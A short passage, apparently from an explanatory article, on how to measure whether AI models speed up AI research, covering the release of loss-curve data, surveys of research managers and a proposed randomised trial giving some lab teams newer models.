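Some of these numbers would be easy to release, but others would help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. Loss curves are also hard to compare between companies, because each tests its models on different text. Pachocki hopes developers will find a common method if they agree to be open.

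A cheaper alternative to experiments that vary labour and compute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, and the surveys of AI's benefits show how unreliable such guesses can be.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial to measure the gain per point. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same chips and similar projects, and compare their results after a few months. If the newer model scored five points higher, its teams would need to achieve about twice as much as the others to reach the threshold, whereas a gain of 9% per point would mean they achieved about one and a half times as much.
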